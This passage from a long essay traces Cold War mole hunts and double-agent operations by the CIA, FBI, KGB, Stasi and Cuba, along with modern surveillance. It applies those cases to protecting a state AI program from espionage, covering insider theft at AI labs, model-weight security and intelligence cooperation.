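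In the autumn of 2000, the FBI obtained material from the KGB's file on "Ramon Garcia" from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for $7 million. Hanssen's name was not in the file, because he had never given it to the KGB. But the file came with a recording of a short telephone call he had with a KGB officer in August 1986. Investigators expected to hear Kelley's voice but recognised Hanssen's. Fingerprints on a plastic bag he had used for a delivery confirmed the identification.

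After that, the FBI took only about three months to arrest Hanssen. It offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, and he accepted. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001 after he left a package at a dead drop. Several years of surveillance had produced only suspicion against Kelley, whom the FBI later cleared. Once the FBI knew whom to watch, surveillance quickly produced evidence for a trial, as it had in Moscow when the KGB followed up Ames's list.

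### Angleton's earlier search

Defectors can also mislead investigators. In December 1961 the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the CIA and said that the KGB had a mole in the agency. He gave a few clues, including that the mole had a Slavic background and had served in Germany. James Angleton, then head of counterintelligence, trusted him, and Angleton's staff investigated dozens of officers. Smithsonian Magazine calls the hunt "corrosive", and The Moscow Times notes that nobody ever found the mole.

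Yurchenko had said that "Robert" was a former CIA employee, which left few candidates, and the CIA could check his story against its personnel records. Golitsyn's clues fitted too many people, because many CIA officers of the 1950s had served in Germany and a fair number came from Slavic families. Golitsyn also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, so Angleton could treat anyone who contradicted him as part of the plot. When Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, the CIA imprisoned him for more than three years, though it later accepted that he was genuine.

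The effects of the hunt outlasted Angleton's forced retirement in 1974. According to the CIA Inspector General's summary in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994), counterintelligence at the agency had not recovered its legitimacy twenty years later, and people used Angleton's "excesses" as an excuse to play down its importance. In November 1985, seven months after Ames began working for the KGB, the CIA's most senior counterintelligence officer told the Senate committee, "We have never found a real 'mole' in CIA." He acknowledged that the agency might have missed one, but he doubted it.

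## The same question in East Germany, Cuba and China

James Angleton feared that the KGB controlled most of the CIA's Soviet agents. He was wrong about the Soviet Union, but by the 1980s something close to this was true in East Germany and Cuba, which had filled the CIA's networks with double agents. Nobody has shown that either country had a mole in the CIA at the time.

### East Germany's double agents

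Western services had many genuine agents in East Germany at first. Between 1945 and 1965 they recruited agents through refugees, who still had relatives, friends and former colleagues at home, according to *Die West-Geheimdienste und die Flüchtlinge aus Ostdeutschland*, an essay by the historian Paul Maddrell. He thinks the services probably had more success in East Germany than anywhere else in the Soviet bloc.

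The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, caught many of these agents. Maddrell (2013), in *Im Fadenkreuz der Stasi*, counted 1,382 espionage cases in the Stasi's monthly investigation reports from October 1955 to October 1989. The figure is approximate because the reports omitted some cases from the 1950s and listed as spies both helpers and partners who only knew about the spying. The Stasi was often sure of a suspect's guilt before it arrested him, because it had evidence from surveillance, mail checks or agents inside the opposing services.

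Information that the KGB passed on from the moles Kim Philby, George Blake and Heinz Felfe helped to wreck British and West German spy networks in East Germany between 1953 and 1955, according to Maddrell's *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89*. Felfe spent ten years in West German foreign intelligence, six of them as deputy head of a section that worked against Soviet espionage. According to a CIA study, the lead to him came from the agency's source in Polish intelligence.

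The Berlin Wall, built in August 1961, stopped most refugees from reaching the West. Western case officers then depended heavily on East Germans who had permission to travel, so the Stasi could influence whom the officers met. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, Markus Wolf, head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm, the HVA, identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans and sent double agents to him.

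Wolf wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in East Germany had either worked for his side from the start or changed sides later. Two former Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, made a similar claim, but admitted that they had tried and failed to place an agent in the CIA. All three men had reason to boast, but American officials have confirmed the main point. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said that double agents in East Germany and Cuba had duped the agency. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years.

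Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, goes further and says that from 1961 to 1989 the agency knew only what Wolf wanted it to know about East Germany. His claims need some caution. He sued the CIA in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. The blog post *Well that was fast…* (2016) also quotes a passage in which he says that Adolf Tolkachev was a double agent. But the KGB's chairman told the Politburo in a closed meeting in September 1986 that the state had just executed Tolkachev, and he had no obvious reason to deceive them. Fischer's account of East Germany and Cuba has much better support.

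### Klaus Kuron and the West German services

The HVA had far more success placing moles in West Germany's own services, including the BND, which collected intelligence abroad, and the BfV, which hunted spies at home. Maddrell describes the two services as "comprehensively defeated". The HVA's sources there warned it whenever investigators came close to one of its spies.

Klaus Kuron handled double agents for the BfV. These were East German spies and intelligence officers who had secretly agreed to work for West Germany. In the early 1980s he offered to spy for the HVA for money and told it who the double agents were.

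The Stasi had the same problem the KGB had with Ames, since arresting the double agents could expose Kuron. In August 1985 Hans-Joachim Tiedge, a senior BfV counterintelligence official with heavy debts and a drinking problem, fled to East Germany. Tiedge also knew about the double agents, so the Stasi could now arrest them and let the BfV blame him. Edward Lee Howard's flight protected Ames in much the same way a month later. One of the double agents was Horst Garau, an HVA officer, who died in an East German prison in 1988. Kuron remained undetected until he gave himself up in October 1990, days after East Germany ceased to exist. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

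Moles in other countries' services may also have helped the Stasi. Braat and de Jong (2022) interviewed a double agent they call M. for *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. He worked against the Stasi for the Dutch security service and, from 1981, for the CIA. Around 1988 his East German handlers suddenly became less cordial. M. suspects that Ames had betrayed him. The Dutch service refused to open its files on the operation, so the suspicion rests mainly on the timing.

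### What Aspillaga revealed about Cuba

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. According to Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been a double agent. Some had been loyal to Fidel Castro from the beginning, and Cuban intelligence had turned others later. False information from these agents had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

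The Cuban government soon supported much of his story. In July, Cuban television began a series called "The CIA War Against Cuba". The first programme named dozens of American diplomats as CIA officers, and the next two presented Cuban double agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*. The Washington Free Beacon reports that there were about four dozen double agents in total, and that Cuban television eventually revealed 27 of them, along with their CIA communications and photographic equipment.

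Castro's government had an obvious propaganda motive for making the CIA look foolish. One former American counterintelligence official also doubted Aspillaga, who sounded to him "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer. The official compared him with Anatoliy Golitsyn, whose vague warnings had led Angleton to pursue innocent colleagues. But Aspillaga gave the CIA names and dates that it could check, and CIA sources told Anderson and Van Atta that these details had convinced them.

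Aspillaga also offered to name 350 Cuban agents abroad, though Time reported that he would wait until they had time to get home safely. The CIA had learned about its worst failure in Cuba, and about Cuba's network overseas, from a Cuban intelligence officer. Its own checks had missed the double agents for more than two decades.

Cuba had at least one important mole in Washington by then. Ana Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in 1985 while already working for Havana. She became its leading analyst on Cuba, and the FBI did not arrest her until September 2001. She admitted identifying four American undercover officers to the Cubans. But she started too late to explain double agents Cuba had been running since the 1960s.

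### How a network fills with false agents

A closed state can gain control of most of an opponent's spy network even if it fools the opponent only half the time. Suppose the CIA recruits two genuine agents and two false ones every year. By the end of each year the state has caught half of the genuine agents, but it never arrests the false ones. After ten years the CIA would have about two genuine agents and 20 false ones, so about 90 percent of its network would be working for the other side.

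The proportion would be even higher if the state forced some of the agents it caught to keep reporting. In a network like this, long and untroubled service is a reason to suspect an agent, though it would normally reassure his case officer.

The CIA's methods of checking agents did not work well in such places. Paul Redmond, whom Orleans quotes, says that a service with no source inside its opponent has to judge an agent by the value of his reports, whether other sources support them and how the case began. Support from other sources proves nothing if they are double agents too. Redmond recalls that officers refused to believe that the other side might control their own cases, "particularly when promotions were involved". The CIA began to develop a formal system for testing its agents in 1987 and introduced it in 1991.

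Moles and false volunteers do different kinds of damage. Kuron's information put genuine agents such as Garau in prison. When Cuban television revealed Cubans who had worked for Castro from the start, the CIA lost no genuine agents, but it had wasted money and time on them and believed their false reports. It had also shown Cuban intelligence who its officers were, how they communicated and what they wanted to know, which would have made any genuine agent easier to find.

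The Cubans whom Havana turned later are harder to classify. They may have begun as genuine agents, in which case someone detected them or they confessed. Nobody has published how many there were or how Havana discovered them.

These cases weaken Viktor Cherkashin's rule that only another agent exposes an agent. East Germany and Cuba beat the CIA largely through their power over their own citizens. They could decide who travelled, expect people to report approaches by foreigners, and send loyal citizens to meet the CIA. Internal surveillance contributed more to their success than to the Soviet arrests of 1985–86. It protected them less from genuine volunteers among their own intelligence officers, such as Aspillaga and Garau.

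### The losses in China

The CIA's worst reported losses since 1985–86 came in China. Mazzetti and colleagues reported in The New York Times in May 2017 that China killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources between the last weeks of 2010 and the end of 2012. Former officials told them that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. In August 2018 Dorfman reported in Foreign Policy that China had executed about 30. Both reports relied on unnamed officials, and the CIA has not published a count.

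Some American investigators suspected a mole, while others thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to contact its agents. A few blamed careless habits, such as using the same routes and meeting places too often.

The main suspect was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a CIA case officer from 1994 to 2007 who later lived in Hong Kong. In April 2010 two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 and promised to look after him for life in exchange for secrets. They then sent him lists of questions. That May he wrote a document about where the CIA would assign officers and about a sensitive operation. When FBI agents secretly searched his hotel rooms in August 2012, they found notebooks containing agents' true names, phone numbers and meeting places. Prosecutors also pointed to hundreds of thousands of dollars in unexplained deposits.

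The FBI arrested Lee in January 2018. He pleaded guilty in May 2019 to conspiring to deliver national defence information to aid a foreign government, and a judge sentenced him to 19 years in prison that November. Prosecutors did not prove in court that he gave China the names in his notebooks, or that any agent died because of him.

The dates fit Lee well, since the losses began about half a year after the Chinese approached him. But he had left the CIA in 2007 and would not normally have known about agents it recruited after that. Howard likewise would not normally have known about agents recruited after he left, and his betrayal also left many losses unexplained.

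### Electronic compromise

A faulty communications system could have exposed agents Lee had never heard of. The CIA contacted many of its sources through ordinary-looking websites with a hidden way to send messages. According to Dorfman, the agency had used the system in the Middle East and then brought it to China, where the intelligence service was much better at monitoring the internet. The version for new and untested sources was supposed to be separate from the one for trusted agents, but a technical error connected them. A Chinese double agent with access to the version for new sources might therefore have led investigators to the one for trusted agents.

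Something similar seems to have happened in Iran. Dorfman and McLaughlin reported for Yahoo News in November 2018 that an Iranian double agent had shown his government one of the CIA's websites, and that Iranian investigators then used Google to look for others like it. In 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the remains of the system and concluded that someone who found one site could have mapped much of the network. The study did not show how China had found the agents.

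A flaw like this can be worse than a mole. Ames could name only the agents he knew about, and the CIA could protect new ones by not telling him about them. A shared flaw puts everyone who uses the system at risk, including agents known to hardly anyone at headquarters. Investigators also can't find it by looking for a colleague with unexplained money.

Lee and the websites may both have contributed. If he gave China even a few names, its security services could have watched those people's internet use, found the websites and then looked for other visitors. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it would explain why investigators found signs of both a human source and a technical failure.

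The China losses fit the Soviet pattern only partly. Under either leading explanation, China got its leads from secrets that the CIA should have protected. But a state that monitors its citizens' internet traffic might also find a suspicious website without help from a mole or a double agent. That would be a success for internal surveillance, and the public record does not rule it out.

### Surveillance since the KGB

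In June 2025 the US Justice Department's Inspector General published an audit of how the FBI protects itself against "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the mass collection and analysis of data to connect people with places, events or things. The data can come from cameras, phones, payments, travel records and online activity. According to the audit, some FBI and CIA officials consider the threat "existential".

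The audit describes a 2018 case in which a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel watched people going in and out of the American embassy in Mexico City. He picked out an FBI official, used the official's phone number to obtain his calls and location data, and used the city's cameras to follow him and identify the people he met. The cartel used this information to intimidate potential informants and killed some of them.

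The hacker began with a known foreigner, as the KGB had when it watched Penkovsky's contact, Janet Chisholm. The KGB needed teams of trained officers on the street to do this, but a criminal organisation could now follow an American official through a foreign capital using data that other people had collected.

Stored records also let investigators examine past meetings. If the KGB's watchers lost a CIA officer one evening in 1980, they could not go back later and see whom he had met. Today a security service that identifies an officer can search old phone and camera records for people who were near him. Suppose a city has 20 million phones, and 2,000 of them were in the right area during a secret meeting. If a second meeting took place elsewhere among another 2,000 phones, about 0.2 phones would be expected at both by chance. Two meetings could therefore be enough to identify an agent who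 carried his phone to both.

In reality, commuters and neighbours often visit the same places, so the search would produce more false matches than this. A trained agent would leave his phone at home, though investigators might notice if he did so only on certain evenings. An officer who has entered a country under one name cannot safely return under another if its border system records fingerprints and faces.

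Software that recognises faces or unusual movements makes surveillance less laborious, but spies are so rare that screening a whole city would flag mostly innocent people. The software is far more useful when investigators already know which foreigner, meeting or website to start from.

Stolen records can provide that starting point by showing whom to watch, as a mole could. Dorfman reported in Foreign Policy in December 2020 that around 2013 Chinese intelligence had begun to identify undercover CIA officers soon after they flew into countries in Africa and Europe. American officials suspected that China was combining stolen personal data with travel records.

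In a secret cable, the CIA told its stations that dozens of informants had been killed, captured or compromised in recent years, The New York Times reported in October 2021. The newspaper linked the losses partly to facial recognition, biometric scans, artificial intelligence and hacking. Other countries had also turned some informants into double agents. But the CIA criticised its officers too, for trusting sources too readily and recruiting them too quickly, mistakes it had made in Cuba.

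Human spying has survived so far. In May 2025 the CIA released videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to contact it, and an official told Reuters that the agency would not be making more if earlier ones had failed. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Reuters reported that the CIA had a source close to him who could track his movements. Maduro's guards included Cuban officers. However, Venezuela's surveillance is much weaker than China's, and the recruitment videos are little evidence of how long the people who answer them will survive.

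The 1980s are now a poor guide to how much surveillance can find without a mole's help. Tolkachev would have much less chance of meeting CIA officers unnoticed in a city full of cameras and phones. Inside information has probably become more valuable too, because a service that obtains one name can now check years of that person's movements in a few hours. The KGB needed months of watching and questioning to turn Ames's list into evidence.

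## What this implies for a state AI program

In the United States and China, companies build the most advanced AI systems. A state AI program would bring that work under government ownership or direct control. Foreign intelligence services would want the program's secrets, and some would try to recruit its staff.

The KGB watched Soviet officials closely, but it caught many of the West's agents because moles in the CIA and FBI named them. If a rival service recruited an engineer in a state AI program, that service's files would be one of the few records of it. This suggests that the program's protection would depend partly on whether its government could obtain those files, as well as on how closely the program watched its staff.

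Espionage history only partly supports this inference. Moles account for half to three-quarters of the known Soviet cases, but almost all of those losses came in one wave.

The inference also assumes that foreign services would have agents in the program. The NSA believes that these services are trying to get agents into private laboratories, and said in a statement that they "are actively targeting their models, research, and people", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure its staff, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic has said how many employees foreign services have recruited.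 A state program would probably be at least as attractive a target, since it might hold military plans as well as the technology.

### A precedent from the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the state program that built the first atomic bombs, had strict security. The US Army guarded its Los Alamos laboratory and censored the mail, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945.

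American codebreakers exposed Fuchs in 1949 by reading wartime Soviet messages that drew on one of his reports. The KGB also used the other side's secrets when it later found Polyakov and Martynov. But by the time Fuchs confessed in January 1950, the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb of almost the same design.

The messages also pointed to Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors had no evidence they could use without revealing the codebreaking, and he never stood trial. Kim Philby, a Soviet mole who was by then MI6's representative in Washington, learned of the codebreaking and told Moscow.

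### What an inside source could not reveal

A mole can name only the agents he knows about. A CIA source in the KGB might have known nothing about GRU agents, and a source in one Chinese service might know nothing about another's agents. An employee who steals secrets to start a company may not appear in any service's files.

A rival can copy some of an AI model's capabilities without an insider. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American models by distillation. In distillation, a company collects another model's answers and uses them to train its own. A mole in a Chinese intelligence service might never hear of the copying, but the American company could look for suspicious patterns in its customers'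 requests.

Hacking is a less clear-cut case. A source in a foreign service's personnel office would do little to stop it, but access to the hackers' own computers could help. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014, watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans while the attack was still going on.

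An invented example shows how much the mix of threats matters. Suppose a program faces ten serious theft attempts: four by hackers, three by employees acting for themselves, and three by a foreign service's agents. A source who can name one in three of that service's agents would stop one attempt on average. Internal controls that stop 30 percent of each kind of attempt would stop three. If the two work independently, together they would stop an average of 3.7.

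On these numbers, internal security provides most of the protection against theft. Penetrating foreign intelligence services would matter more if foreign agents made most of the attempts or were much better than other thieves at getting past the controls. The second is quite likely, because a professional service can train its agents and tell them what to avoid.

### Late warnings

Vitaly Yurchenko's defection exposed Howard when he had been spying for about seven months, but Ronald Pelton had already been spying for more than five years. Even a correct tip may take years to have an effect, and in Polyakov's case the delay was six years.

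AI secrets may not keep their value that long. If a secret loses half its value every six months, it retains about a thousandth of its original value after five years. Nobody has measured the real rate, which must differ between, say, a faster training method and a data centre design. But a warning as late as the one about Pelton would not stop a rival from using what it had stolen in the first year.

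How much a late warning helps depends on what the spy is stealing. An agent who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may do most of his damage in one night, because whoever receives them can run the model without repeating the training. Another agent might report every month on which experiments had worked. Exposing him after a year would not recover what he had already passed on, but it would protect the program's later discoveries.

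Fast progress therefore makes old thefts matter less by the time anyone discovers them, but it also means a rival needs a steady supply of new secrets. An agent who has to keep delivering them is at greater risk of being exposed, by a mole in the rival's intelligence service or by the program's security staff, than one who steals once and leaves.

A government also cannot get a source like Ames at will, since he and Hanssen both volunteered. Its intelligence service can respond quickly to volunteers, as the KGB did with Ames and the CIA failed to do with Tolkachev. The CIA is trying to attract more volunteers with recruitment videos in Mandarin, though a source in a Chinese ministry would not necessarily know who was spying on American AI.

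### How the known AI cases came to light

The best-documented theft from an AI company was discovered without help from a foreign source. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers in May 2022. According to prosecutors, he got past the company's checks by pasting the text into the notes application on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

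Google questioned Ding in December 2023 after it noticed a later upload, and accepted his assurance that he had kept nothing. Weeks later, it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a new AI company. It then searched his network records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

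Economic espionage requires intending the theft to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that it will, but it does not require a case officer. In April 2026, a former CIA officer told senators that a Google engineer, almost certainly Ding, had used stolen AI secrets to build a company (Macias, 2026, *Google engineer stole AI secrets for China, Senate hears in explosive testimony*). If Ding acted mainly on his own initiative, even an excellent source in Chinese intelligence might not have known about him.

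In the other prominent case, the first clue was an audio recorder that OpenAI staff found on 30 September 2026. It was concealed in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, near the room on several dates. On 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. That day security staff found his unattended bag, containing his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

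The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and that the Saudi government had booked the flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay his whole bail. This might suggest that he was acting for a foreign state, but a government may also help a citizen in trouble abroad. At a hearing on 24 November, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

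He granted bail of $1 million and required an ankle monitor. The defence had told the court that prosecutors acknowledged finding no new evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that there were no grounds to assume the investigation was over, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

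Ordinary company security did better in these two cases than the Cold War record would suggest. But a hidden recorder and a large upload are the kind of evidence it finds most easily, because innocent employees rarely leave either. An engineer who repeated on holiday what he remembered from meetings would leave much less evidence.

The public record probably also overrepresents cases that companies solved themselves. If a source in a foreign service had named a laboratory employee, the government would have good reason to hide the source's role, as the KGB did for Ames. It might let the company dismiss the employee for a minor offence, and the case would never reach court. Two public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often foreign sources have helped.

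### What tighter security can do

Most published proposals for protecting AI start with security inside the laboratory. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for disloyal employees.

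These measures can limit what a spy takes even if nobody identifies him, which a mole in a rival service cannot do. They suit model weights particularly well because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days, and such a transfer is hard to explain away. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way.

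Research ideas are much harder to contain than model weights. The main idea behind a better training method may fit on one page or in someone's memory. Limiting how many people learn it helps, but researchers need to discuss their work. An inside source therefore seems likely to be most useful when the secrets are ideas rather than weights. This is an inference from the Cold War cases, in which moles could memorize agents' names.

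Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for government-grade security in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the laboratories protected their secrets so poorly that China could easily steal them. He wanted data centres cut off from the internet, much stricter vetting, and work done in secure rooms. He also expected the government to take a leading part in building advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. The essay's description of the laboratories reflects conditions in 2024.

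They have tightened security since then. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers still called for tighter limits on employee access after the OpenAI arrest. Alfozan's alleged conduct supports such limits, since the complaint says that he had no authority to enter the room.

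In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat spying on rival AI projects as part of deterrence. They expect a state that fears a rival's lead to start by learning about the rival's projects, and then perhaps to sabotage them, sometimes through recruited insiders who could tamper with weights or training data. Arresting an insider later might not reveal the damage. They do not argue that a state should use its sources in rival services to protect its own laboratory, but an intelligence service that spies on rival AI projects could do that too. A source who reports on a rival's AI plans might also learn where the rival gets some of its information.

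### State programs and private laboratories

A private laboratory can receive the same warning as a state program. If a CIA source reports that a foreign service has recruited an engineer at a particular company, the FBI can tell the company or investigate without telling it. According to Lotz, the NSA says it is already working with the laboratories on foreign intelligence threats. The argument from the Cold War is therefore a reason for laboratories to work closely with an intelligence service, which they can do without state ownership.

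State ownership might still make it easier for the intelligence service to pass on warnings about suspected spies. The program's security officers would probably have clearances, and the service could ask them to move a suspect to harmless work without explaining why. A company may have foreign investors, and the government may not trust some of its staff with the warning. The company might also dismiss the suspect at once and so alert the rival service that someone had named him, much as the KGB's quick arrests endangered Ames.

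Government efforts to adapt are recent. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, former State Department official David Feith argues that much of America's sensitive technology has moved from government laboratories into private companies. He says Chinese intelligence has every reason to follow it there, and that the agencies that protect American secrets must do the same. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

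The evidence about the FBI's capacity is mixed. That month the bureau announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53 percent rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to the legislative news site Legis1 (2026). More arrests could mean better detection or simply more spying, and the figures do not show how many cases involved AI or began with a foreign source. In October 2025, Senator Mark Warner published figures showing nearly a quarter of FBI agents working on immigration enforcement, which suggests less capacity for counterintelligence.

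The case of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, shows that a government can have useful intelligence and still fail to protect a company. Alice Huang was an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Revell (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that American officials suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, and that she met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, several times while under American surveillance.

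Tangermann (2026) reports in *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* that American intelligence had tracked her contacts with China's main spy agency. The investigation he describes is into whether she broke the law on registering as a foreign agent, despite the headline. Jensen Huang says he learned of the suspicion from The New York Times, which would mean nobody had warned him.

A counterintelligence expert asked why the FBI and CIA did not step in (Factkeepers, *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen*, 2026). The agencies may have held back because a warning could have revealed how they were following her contacts, but no official has said so. Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a Chinese*, reported that President Trump chose not to act on the intelligence. State ownership would hardly have solved that problem,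 because Trump would also have been in charge of the program.

Some arrangements fall between leaving AI to private laboratories and running a full state program. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", a four-member team led by Jay Clayton to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Clayton also oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. In principle he could ensure that a CIA warning reached a private laboratory without the government owning the laboratory.

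A closer connection also creates a risk, because the program would share its secrets, its suspicions and its employees' personal details with the intelligence service, where a mole could sell them. Hanssen found documents in the FBI's own computer system about its hunt for a mole. A rival could also get some of this information without a mole. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Such records list debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a recruiter would want to know about an AI researcher.

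### An American program and a Chinese one

An American state program could vet its staff more strictly than a company can, but American law would still keep it from watching them as closely as the KGB watched Soviet officials. It would therefore have a greater need for sources inside Chinese intelligence, and the CIA may have fewer of those than it once did. The CIA's loss of agents in China after 2010 is usually counted as a loss of information about China. If any of those agents had access to Chinese intelligence operations, the United States also lost people who might have warned it about Chinese spies on its own soil. No public evidence shows that any of them had such access.

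The Nvidia affair suggests that American intelligence still gets some information about Chinese spying. The information in this case could have come from an informant, intercepted messages or surveillance of Alice Huang, and the published reports do not establish which.

A Chinese program would start with much stronger internal surveillance. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. That would make it harder for the CIA to meet them at leisure, as it had met Polyakov in New Delhi and Bokhan in Athens. A Chinese researcher who wanted to help the Americans would be closer to Tolkachev's position in Moscow, but with far more cameras around him.

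Tolkachev nevertheless lasted more than six years, until Howard gave him away. China would have the same reason as the KGB to look for sources in American intelligence, and it has already approached at least one former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee. If the CIA recruited a scientist in a Chinese AI program, his safety would depend on how few people in Washington knew his name and whether his system for contacting the agency was secure.

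The United States could therefore make a Chinese program less secure by protecting the CIA's files, even if nothing changed inside the Chinese laboratory. China could also make an American program less secure by finding the CIA's sources in Chinese intelligence services before they identified China's spies.
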